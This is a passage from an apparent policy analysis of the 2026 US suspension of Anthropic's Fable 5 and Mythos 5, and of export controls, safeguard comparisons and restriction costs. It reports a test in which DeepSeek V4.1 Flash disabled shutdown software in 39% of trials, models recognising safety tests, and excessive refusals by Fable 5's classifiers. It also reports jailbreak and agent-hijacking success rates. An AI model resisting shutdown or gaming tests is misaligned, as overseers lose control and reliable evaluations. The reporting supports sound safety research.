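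Two weeks later, Fable 5 was available again, but the foreign partners had still not regained access to Mythos 5. *US tightens AI export controls, extending restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6* (Ko, 2026) reported that South Korea was trying to secure access to the newest American models, including GPT-5.6, without clear results. In early July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described European allies as frustrated that Washington was still deciding who could use the models with the strongest hacking abilities.

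The suspension probably did little immediate economic damage. AI Frontiers notes that GPT-5.5 remained available and could do most of the work that European customers wanted from Fable 5. European governments had also not yet built American models deeply into public administration or critical infrastructure. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen warns, however, that businesses already rely on AI for processes that may not work without a strong model, so a cut-off during a diplomatic conflict could seriously hurt the economy. The suspension does not really test that claim, because it lasted eighteen days and affected only one company's newest models.

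Europeans also disagreed about what the episode meant. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) described it as a step towards making cut-offs of foreign services normal. An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called it a security problem that needed better governance and rejected the idea of a kill switch aimed at Europe. The American explanation, which cited a security flaw, supports IAPP's view of the motive. But a hospital that loses access to a model has the same problem whatever the motive, and the episode showed every government that the United States can cut off access in an evening.

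### Building domestic models

Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin responded to the shutdown by calling on Europe to develop and run its own models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", with European countries investing jointly in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. South Korean experts made a similar case for a domestic model in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026). A country with its own capable model could keep using it during any dispute with Washington or Beijing, although it would still need foreign chips to train its next model.

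The main objection is that Europe cannot afford to catch up. Meta plans to invest $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, yet according to AI Frontiers its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Geiping says that Mistral, the leading French developer, has "fallen far behind" over the past two years, and that Europe lacks the data centres and electricity a newcomer would need. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks that even one successful company would be too few, so the total cost would be higher.

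Europe could aim for less than a frontier model of its own. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defines digital sovereignty as being able to keep using critical technology during a conflict, which does not require self-sufficiency. A domestic model a year behind the frontier could keep offices and factories running, but governments can already get that kind of protection much more cheaply by downloading an open-weight model.

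### Using Chinese open-weight models

According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, American export controls cannot block the supply of Chinese models, and the most capable of these can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 can do. For ordinary work, downloading one is the quickest protection against another cut-off.

An open Chinese model is a poor substitute for Project Glasswing, which is valuable because it gives defenders a strong model before attackers have one. When a Chinese developer publishes weights, a criminal group can download them on the same day as a hospital. An open model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview would help Europeans find flaws in their own software, but they would have no head start in fixing them.

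Future supply is also uncertain, since DeepSeek and MiniMax have become more cautious about publishing weights. Hein warns against counting on any commercial company to keep publishing them. If a Chinese model carries systemic risk and its developer ignores the AI Act, the Commission would have to choose between enforcing the Act and keeping Europe's main alternative to American models on the market.

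### Securing access by agreement

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks that Europe will not be able to compete with models like Mythos and should obtain them through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy. American developers are short of computing power, which gives Europe something to offer. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe could build data centres for them and coordinate with Japan, South Korea and other countries that the chip industry depends on. Access by agreement is the only one of the three remedies that could give European defenders the best models within months.

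An American developer cannot guarantee access that its government may forbid. A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 online in June, and moving the servers to Frankfurt would not have helped either, because Lutnick's order applied worldwide. The United States could still cut off access to models hosted in European data centres, though doing so would be more expensive.

A promise therefore has to come from Washington, whose policy has been hard to predict. The administration reversed itself in about two weeks on AISI, the testing body of one of its closest allies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that American companies face uncertainty too, over who can join the White House's own "trusted partner" programme. An agreement would be more useful if it guaranteed notice before any suspension and let existing users keep their access while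 the two governments talked. The United States would presumably insist on an exception for emergencies, and it described the June order as an emergency.

Washington may also want something in return for access to American models. In November, it proposed turning Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a broader economic security pact. EU countries objected that the definitions were vague and that the pact could limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Europe could get better access to the models but be less free to enforce the AI Act against the companies that make them.

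## How well the safeguards on American and Chinese models hold up

A European hospital that downloads a Chinese model as a fallback needs to know how easily someone could misuse it, and so does an American lawmaker who wants to restrict it. Public comparisons often confuse what the law requires of a developer, what the developer promises, and how the released model behaves. A developer can obey every applicable law and still release a model that readily helps with hacking.

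### What the law requires

No US federal statute requires developers to build safeguards into general-purpose models. The main state law is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its framework, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for the framework.

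| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Required refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No general duty; pre-release review is voluntary | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents | None |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Assess security and file with the regulator | At least 95% on a set of questions, mostly about content |
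| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | None |

Only China requires a particular refusal rate, and that requirement applies to services inside the country, not to weights that foreigners download. SB 53 probably doesn't cover several Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of the law's compute threshold, and CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million.

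China also has guidance for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national cybersecurity standards committee recommends that model providers and open-source communities warn users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. The recommendations are not legally binding.

### What developers promise

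Leading American companies usually release a new model with a system card that reports the results of their safety tests. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official who favours restrictions on Chinese models says that Chinese developers neither test rigorously nor publish much. There is good evidence that they publish little. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), and only nine had published results by launch. However, the companies may have run other tests privately, and the count gives a minor model from 2022 the same weight as the best model of summer 2026.

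Z.ai promised more than most when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It said that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. (Concordia and Z.ai wrote the open-weight framework together, so Wagner is not a complete outsider.)

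According to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to the downloaded weights.

### DeepSeek in 2025

The claim that Chinese models have weaker safeguards is based largely on an evaluation that CAISI published in September 2025. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. One test combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference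 models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

A gap that large is hard to explain by test conditions. The American group also included gpt-oss, which has open weights, so CAISI was not just comparing open models with closed ones. Chinese testers have found weaknesses in Chinese models too. CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, reported that the rate of harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% under attack, or tripled, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT's statement doesn't include the starting rate or the model's name.

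DeepSeek has since replaced all three models CAISI tested, so the 94% figure is a poor guide to the models a user would download today.

### Newer tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, completed on July 8, 2026, is much less one-sided. In one private test, CAISI gave the model 30 hacking requests with clearly malicious or unauthorised purposes. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it to do as an agent. Whether the model refuses seems to depend more on malicious wording than on how dangerous the task is.

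In biology, GLM-5.2 complied with sensitive requests less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and its answers were more detailed than the American models' answers. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the test measures the model's compliance, not how much an attacker would gain. GLM-5.2 did best as an agent handling email, calendars and documents, where none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI's software kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than other open-weight models but not as well as closed American ones.

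Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. This result provides little basis for comparing Chinese and American safeguards, because the institutes tested the American models with their filters switched off, as CAISI had done with Mythos Preview, and reported no refusal rate for them to compare with Kimi K3's.

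CAISI compared safeguards directly in the GLM-5.2 assessment, but under unequal conditions. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with filters on, but ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights without adding filters. It cautions that the developers' own APIs might give different results.

CAISI's method is a good way to measure what an attacker can get, because an attacker would choose the unfiltered copy. But it is a poor test of whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than Anthropic does, because it compares Z.ai's training alone with Anthropic's training and filters together. To test that, an evaluator would have to compare open-weight models from both countries, or hosted services from both.

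### Why political refusals are a poor guide

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Chinese academic team, produced the opposite ranking. It tested nine models for use in education, partly with 250 requests that a model ought to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused between 39.5% and 50.4% of these requests. GLM-5.1 and two DeepSeek V4 models refused between 94.7% and 99.0%, and ByteDance's Doubao refused 61.1%.

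Much of this difference comes from requests that violate Chinese norms. The Chinese models' lead was 28.9 percentage points larger on those requests than on requests that would be harmful anywhere. They still refused more of the universally harmful requests than the American models did, which is evidence that Chinese models are not less safe across the board. But the team designed its test for classrooms, and a model that does well on it may still build an exploit for a hacker.

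*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) measured how often four Chinese models explicitly refused requests in English and showed how much their refusals on political subjects depended on the country in question.

| Model | Refused when the subject was China | Refused when the subject was foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% |
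| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% |

Chinese developers have a legal reason to train for such refusals, because their services must pass the content tests before launch. A model can do fairly well on those tests by learning to recognise forbidden subjects. That skill is of limited use against hacking, because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same exploit. The model has to either judge what the request is for or refuse both users. Biology poses a similar problem, since vaccine researchers and people planning an attack can need some of the same information.

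Even on nonpolitical topics, a model that refuses many requests is not necessarily safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Two small Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both refused fewer than 1% of the harmless requests, but DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 29.7% of the harmful ones and Qwen-2.5-7B with 0.2%.

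*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found something similar when it tested four newer Chinese models on a Chinese-language set of safety questions. Kimi K2.5 refused 31.7% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 only 11.9%, yet Kimi gave more unsafe answers (28.4% against 23.6%). MiniMax M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave substantially fewer unsafe answers than either. Chinese developers differ so much that a result for DeepSeek's models is weak evidence about Alibaba's.

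### What happens to safeguards after release

A developer trains a model's refusals into its weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of additional training can undo safety training. Even harmless training, such as adapting a model to a company's own work, can weaken the safeguards by accident.

Modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which gives some protection. But once one capable team publishes an altered copy, others can use it without doing that work themselves. The original developer can't make people install a corrected version, so copies with a weakness that researchers discover a month after release may remain in use for years.

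The most durable safeguard for open-weight models is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because users cannot reactivate knowledge the model never had. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted tampering far better than models that developers had added safeguards to after training, without doing worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt, and researchers don't yet know exactly which material produces which abilities. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, since much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

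The developer of a closed model can keep changing the model's safeguards, as Anthropic did in June when it trained a new classifier for Fable 5. Every user got the stronger filter as soon as the service came back, whether they wanted it or not. Closed models also have weaknesses, such as the bypass that Amazon's researchers had just found. Tse and colleagues note that some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can override its refusals.

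Organisations that run an open model for legitimate purposes can add filters too. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent is allowed to do and whether it works in an isolated environment. A bank can therefore use Kimi K3 more safely than tests of the model's safeguards suggest, but these measures do not restrain a criminal who runs the same weights.

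### Whether Chinese safeguards are weaker

The safeguards on leading Chinese models are weaker against determined misuse than those on leading American models, mainly because the Chinese models are open-weight. American open-weight models such as gpt-oss have the same weakness, but a Chinese model offered only through an API would not.

It is harder to show that Chinese companies train their models less carefully. DeepSeek's models did far worse than American ones in 2025, and GLM-5.2 lagged in biology a year later, but it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. Jailbreak results also vary with the language. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that in English, jailbreaks overcame 74.5% of the Chinese models' initial refusals and 40.7% of the American models'. In French, the figures were 60.2% and 48.0%. Among the American models, the English figures ranged from 8.3% for Claude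 Opus 4.7 to 81.4% for the older GPT-4o.

The evaluators have national interests at stake. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts exports to Chinese AI companies. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* links CAISI's 2025 evaluation to a White House plan to secure American leadership in AI. That evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, a finding relevant to propaganda but not to weapons or hacking. Still, CAISI published results favorable to GLM-5.2, which it would have left out if it only wanted to discredit Chinese models.

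Political interests may affect what gets tested and published more than they affect the scores. The former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. Until this year, the UK institute had published evaluations only of American systems.

Similar caution applies to the Chinese studies. ELBench received funding from Shanghai's education authorities and used a Chinese model, Qwen3.6, to grade open-ended answers. However, the team chose Qwen3.6 because its grades agreed best with those of human experts.

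Other Chinese institutions have looked beyond political content. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers hacking, manipulation, deception and self-replication. In October, the Beijing group Fangcun AI published 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run without funding or private access from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, but it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. These tests examine whether an agent stays under its user's control, not whether it helps a user do harm.

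Fangcun also cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. If models behave better when they recognise a test, both countries' published results may overstate how safe their models are in ordinary use. Comparisons with older models, which rarely recognised tests, may also exaggerate how much Chinese safeguards have improved.

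## What national restrictions cost, and who pays

Restrictions on AI models lead to expenses, delays and lost work, which fall on different people. The developer pays to comply with the rules and loses sales while a model is off the market. Its customers have to wait for the model, which may then refuse some of their harmless requests. When security staff can't use a model to find flaws, people who depend on the unrepaired software are left at risk.

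Sound figures are rare. Most of the available numbers come from the restricted companies themselves or from businesses that sell related services.

| Cost | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | No sound figure | No sound figure | €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system (2021 estimate); none for frontier models |
| Delay | Up to 30 days of government review, then an unlimited period with trusted partners | 45 working days plus negotiations for an ordinary licence; almost none for an automatic one | No required wait before release |
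| Lost sales | No sound figure | No sound figure | No sound figure |
| Wrongly refused requests | Fable 5 flagged under 5% of sessions at launch, rightly or wrongly | Filing rules allow up to 5% on one set of test questions | No sound figure |
| Blocked security work | American partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks | No figure; Anthropic does not offer its models there | Access to Mythos came about two months late |

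### Complying with the rules

In the United States, most of the expense comes from testing and safeguards. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. After the suspension, it promised to create teams to work on the government's research priorities and to have its engineers work alongside government testers. It gave no cost for any of this. Even a full account of the spending would overstate the cost of government policy, because Anthropic would have built some of the safeguards anyway.

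Customers may have to comply too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on the nationality of the people using AI. The firm sells this kind of advice, but a company that had built Fable 5 into its own product would have found it as hard as Anthropic did to check every user's citizenship.

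When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at around €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants. The estimate does not indicate what OpenAI or Anthropic spends, because the Commission was arguing for its own proposal and lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models later.

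In China, writing and running a few thousand test questions for the domestic filing is a minor expense for a company that can train a frontier model. The new export entries have not taken effect, so no developer has yet paid for an ordinary licence under them.

### What the June suspension cost Anthropic

Fable 5 was offline for everyone for about eighteen days. It had been out for only three days, so few of the hundreds of millions of people with access can have come to rely on it. Customers who went back to Claude Opus 4.8 were still paying Anthropic.

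Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $47 billion at the launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. At that rate, the company takes in about $2.3 billion from all its products in eighteen days. The suspension can have cost it only a fraction of that in immediate sales, but outsiders cannot tell what fraction.

Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, gives no dollar amount for losses from the suspension. Anthropic warned that similar government actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm". It also warned of "material revenue losses", but in connection with February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain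 risk. Such warnings are weak evidence of actual losses, because companies list risks broadly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits.

The company's later results don't settle the question. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the change to the cost of short-term computing. The suspension cannot have directly caused much of the change, because all but its last hours fell in the profitable second quarter. Third-quarter revenue rose to $17 billion, although growth slowed, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Some customers may have become wary of depending on Anthropic, but growth that fast would probably have slowed anyway.

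FutureSearch, an outside company that sells forecasting software, tried to isolate the controls' effect in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). It updated its financial model of Anthropic on June 18 and compared the results with its earlier ones. Its median forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the chance of a stock market listing by late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%. Its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

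Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks before FutureSearch's median forecast, so the feared delay did not happen. The unchanged revenue forecast is weak evidence that the suspension had little effect on revenue, because the forecast's range before the suspension, $58 billion to $145 billion, was too wide to reveal a loss of several hundred million dollars.

### Whether customers switched

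Much of the evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of competing models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on OpenRouter's data, puts Anthropic's share of traffic at 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch and 17.6% in the last week of June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in between, and its share rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. The post concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost.

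The same data give reasons to doubt this. MiniMax, which no government had restricted, lost 4.3 percentage points over those two weeks, more than Anthropic's 3.1. GLM-5.2 was new, capable and cheap, so it would have drawn customers from other developers whatever happened to Fable 5. Total traffic was also growing. Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, slightly fewer than in launch week but over a fifth more than in the week before Fable 5 came out.

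American companies had also begun moving to Chinese models long before June. A CNBC investigation found that Chinese models had handled at least 30% of enterprise traffic on OpenRouter every week since early February (cited in Park, 2026, *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%*). Bloomberg put their share of American companies' traffic at roughly 60% in July (cited in eWeek, 2026, *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*). Price is a large part of the reason. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 with Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

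OpenRouter's figures overstate the shift's effect on revenue. Its customers want to switch between models easily, while many large companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Cheaper models also bring in much less money per token.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts the businesses that pay for AI. Among its customers that do, the share paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July (Fortune, 2026). Ramp's data on more than 70,000 American companies also showed OpenAI gaining on Anthropic by late August and Fable 5 attracting less business than expected (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*). The suspension may be one reason. Fable 5's high price and the number of requests it would not answer are others.

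### Requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through distillation. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests and the user got a notice. The API refused flagged requests unless the developer had turned on the same fallback.

At launch, Anthropic said that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varies widely between users, because most people never ask about viruses or exploits. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back in about 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI reported that the model refused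 nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

Vals AI also tested Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it had refused, and 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure, so the classifiers must have blocked well over a third of the questions. It is hard to see how answering exam questions like these would help an attacker, so this is probably the closest thing to a measured rate of wrong refusals, though it applies only to people who ask that kind of question. Anthropic's 5% covers all users but mixes harmless requests with dangerous ones.

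Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had reduced biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% in the company's own tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results should notice the difference most. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that professionals cannot yet use Fable 5 for biology research or drug development. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for everyone for weeks or months. In effect, biologists had to wait so that other users, such as programmers, could start using it sooner.

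Most of this burden was Anthropic's choice and would have existed without the June order. The government is responsible for the extra coding requests that the new classifier blocks. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, another article from The Batch's publisher, reports that some users complained about these blocks after the model returned. Measuring the increase would require running the same harmless requests through the old and new classifiers, and no sound figure of this kind exists.

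### Security work that defenders could not do

Losing Fable 5 made little difference to most security staff. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its classifiers passed hacking-related requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 stayed online. Attackers lost just as little, unless they knew how to bypass the classifiers.

Losing Mythos 5 was potentially more serious, because it was far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as building exploits. American partners in Project Glasswing went without it for two weeks, and foreign partners for longer. However, the order did not cover the older Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had told partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to it or somewhat better in most cases. A partner that kept using Mythos Preview would have lost only that improvement.

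We cannot estimate how many flaws Glasswing's partners missed during the suspension from the rate at which they found them in their first weeks. They probably found the easiest ones first, and the software's owners also need time to fix them. It is also hard to put a price on a missed flaw, because most never lead to an attack but a single one could shut down a hospital network.

Ordinary access rules have probably hurt defenders outside the United States more than the suspension did. European organisations waited two months longer for access than the first American ones, and Chinese companies cannot buy Anthropic's models at all.

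### How much of a lead a delay uses up

A new model is most valuable to its developer while no rival can match it. The simplest way to measure the cost of a delay is to divide its length by the length of that lead:

share of lead used = days of delay ÷ days of lead.

A 30-day review uses about 11% of a nine-month lead (30 of 270 days) and 25% of a four-month lead (30 of 120 days). Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models fall between four and nine months. As the lead shrinks, a review of fixed length uses a larger share of it.

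These percentages overstate the loss if the developer can keep using the model internally. A lead's value comes partly from sales and partly from the model's help in building its successor. Suppose each accounts for half. If researchers keep using the model during a review that takes up a quarter of the lead, the developer loses a quarter of the sales value, or 12.5% of the total.

The American framework makes this harder because it reportedly requires the developer to limit its own employees' access during the review. If that halved internal use, the company would also lose an eighth of the research half, for a total loss of 18.75%.

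Delaying a model's release can also slow rivals. A competitor that trains on the model's public answers cannot start until the model is public, so the delay postpones part of the lead instead of shortening it. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all go through the same review, none of them gains on the others. The June order, by contrast, applied to Anthropic alone and left GPT-5.5 on sale. Eighteen days is 15% of a four-month lead, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was probably shorter than that.

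In China, the nine-week process for an ordinary licence would use up more than half of a four-month lead, but few sales would need one.

### How long a restriction keeps a capability away

A restriction denies people a capability only until they can get a comparable model elsewhere. If a government withholds a model for a year and an open-weight equivalent appears after five months, the restriction denies the capability for those five months and then mostly costs the country's own developer sales for the other seven.

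How soon a substitute arrives depends on what the user wants to do. In June, customers who wanted a strong programming assistant could switch to GPT-5.5 immediately and to GLM-5.2 within days. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, existing models could already produce the behaviour in Amazon's report. The first open-weight model that could build exploits at the level of Mythos Preview took about five months to arrive.

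A substitute may also save less money than its lower price suggests. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000, which cancels part of GLM-5.2's price advantage.

Costs would probably rise for many businesses if Beijing cut off access to China's best models, as The Straits Times reported, but no sound estimate of the increase exists. A company that replaced DeepSeek V4 Pro with Fable 5 would pay about 14 times as much per output token. Few companies would need to make that switch, because they could keep running weights they had already downloaded or buy access to a cheaper model.

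### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep a widely useful software technology from foreigners. In the early 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market software only with short keys, usually 40 bits, while American customers could get 128-bit keys. Each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke the export-grade encryption in Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

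Foreign programmers soon provided what American companies could not export. Two Australians wrote a free full-strength encryption library, SSLeay, which later became the widely used OpenSSL. In 1999, researchers from George Washington University and Network Associates counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. Network Associates was an American company that sold encryption software and wanted looser rules. In January 2000, the US government began to let companies export most commercial encryption after a single technical review.

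Substitutes eventually defeated the export controls on encryption, but this took most of a decade. Meanwhile, many foreigners used the weak encryption that came with their browser, even though stronger software was free. American intelligence agencies may well have considered that delay a success. The controls also left behind a security flaw that nobody had planned for. Programs kept supporting the old export-grade keys, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using them.

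Frontier models are much harder to replace than encryption software. A few good programmers could write an encryption library from published mathematics, but a rival to Fable 5 needs large numbers of advanced chips, whose export the United States also controls. An encryption library also stayed good enough once written, whereas a Chinese model that matches April's best American model in September is still months behind the newest one. Both differences should make controls on AI models more effective than controls on encryption were. But a single developer that publishes its weights can supply the whole world in a day.

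The comparison with encryption controls also fails because encryption is mainly defensive. Weakening it abroad exposed ordinary users, but restricting a model that can hack may protect them, as long as defenders use the delay to secure their systems.

### What a delay can prevent

The most concrete benefit of a delay is time to find flaws in software, write fixes and get users to install them. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to write a fix and allows another 30 for users to install it before publishing the details. Those 120 days fit within the five months between Mythos Preview and the first open-weight model to match it at building exploits, but only for flaws that defenders found in the first month.

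Users are often slow to install fixes. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 spread partly through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed in March. A former White House official estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

Longer delays bring diminishing returns. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders with early access fix half of the remaining flaws each month. They fix 500 in the first month, 250 in the second and 125 in the third. Each month uses up the same amount of the developer's lead, but the third prevents only a quarter as much harm as the first.

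This benefit depends on defenders having the model while attackers don't. The 30-day American review doesn't provide that by itself, because trusted partners get the model only after the review. The June suspension took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well, and mainly gave Anthropic time to train a better classifier for Fable 5.

Whether that was worth eighteen days depends on how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's tests suggest that the suspension prevented very little, but Anthropic had an interest in that result. Officials also had some reason for caution. Anthropic disclosed that, in a brief test before the launch, the UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that removes all of a model's safeguards. Someone who completed that work could have used Fable 5 much like Mythos 5.

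Suppose the suspension cost Anthropic and its customers $100 million in total, a figure chosen only for illustration. It would break even if it lowered the chance of another $10 billion attack like NotPetya by one percentage point, since 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. A developer has reason to underestimate it, because the developer bears much of the cost of a restriction and gets little of the benefit. Officials have reason to overestimate it, because they would be blamed for an attack but not for lost sales.

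## How access rules affect joint testing and safety research

Some of the people who lose access to a restricted model are trying to find out how dangerous it is. They include government testers in allied countries, university researchers and the security staff who report flaws to software makers. Some of them need only another team's results or a colleague's advice, and different rules apply to those than to the model itself.

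| Form of cooperation | What has to cross the border | US rule that could stop it | Chinese rule that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by a foreign institute before release | Requests and answers; rarely the weights | An export order like the one of June 2026, or an informal request to the developer | None for API access under the draft; ordinary licence for a copy of unpublished weights |
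| Joint test exercises | Test questions, settings and results | Secrecy rules and export controls, for sensitive questions | Proposed licence for technology that finds vulnerabilities with AI |
| Replication by outside researchers | Weights or API access | None for published weights | Proposed automatic licence for new open weights |
| Exchange of staff | Know-how | Deemed-export rules | Licence for restricted technology that leaves China; automatic for some joint research |
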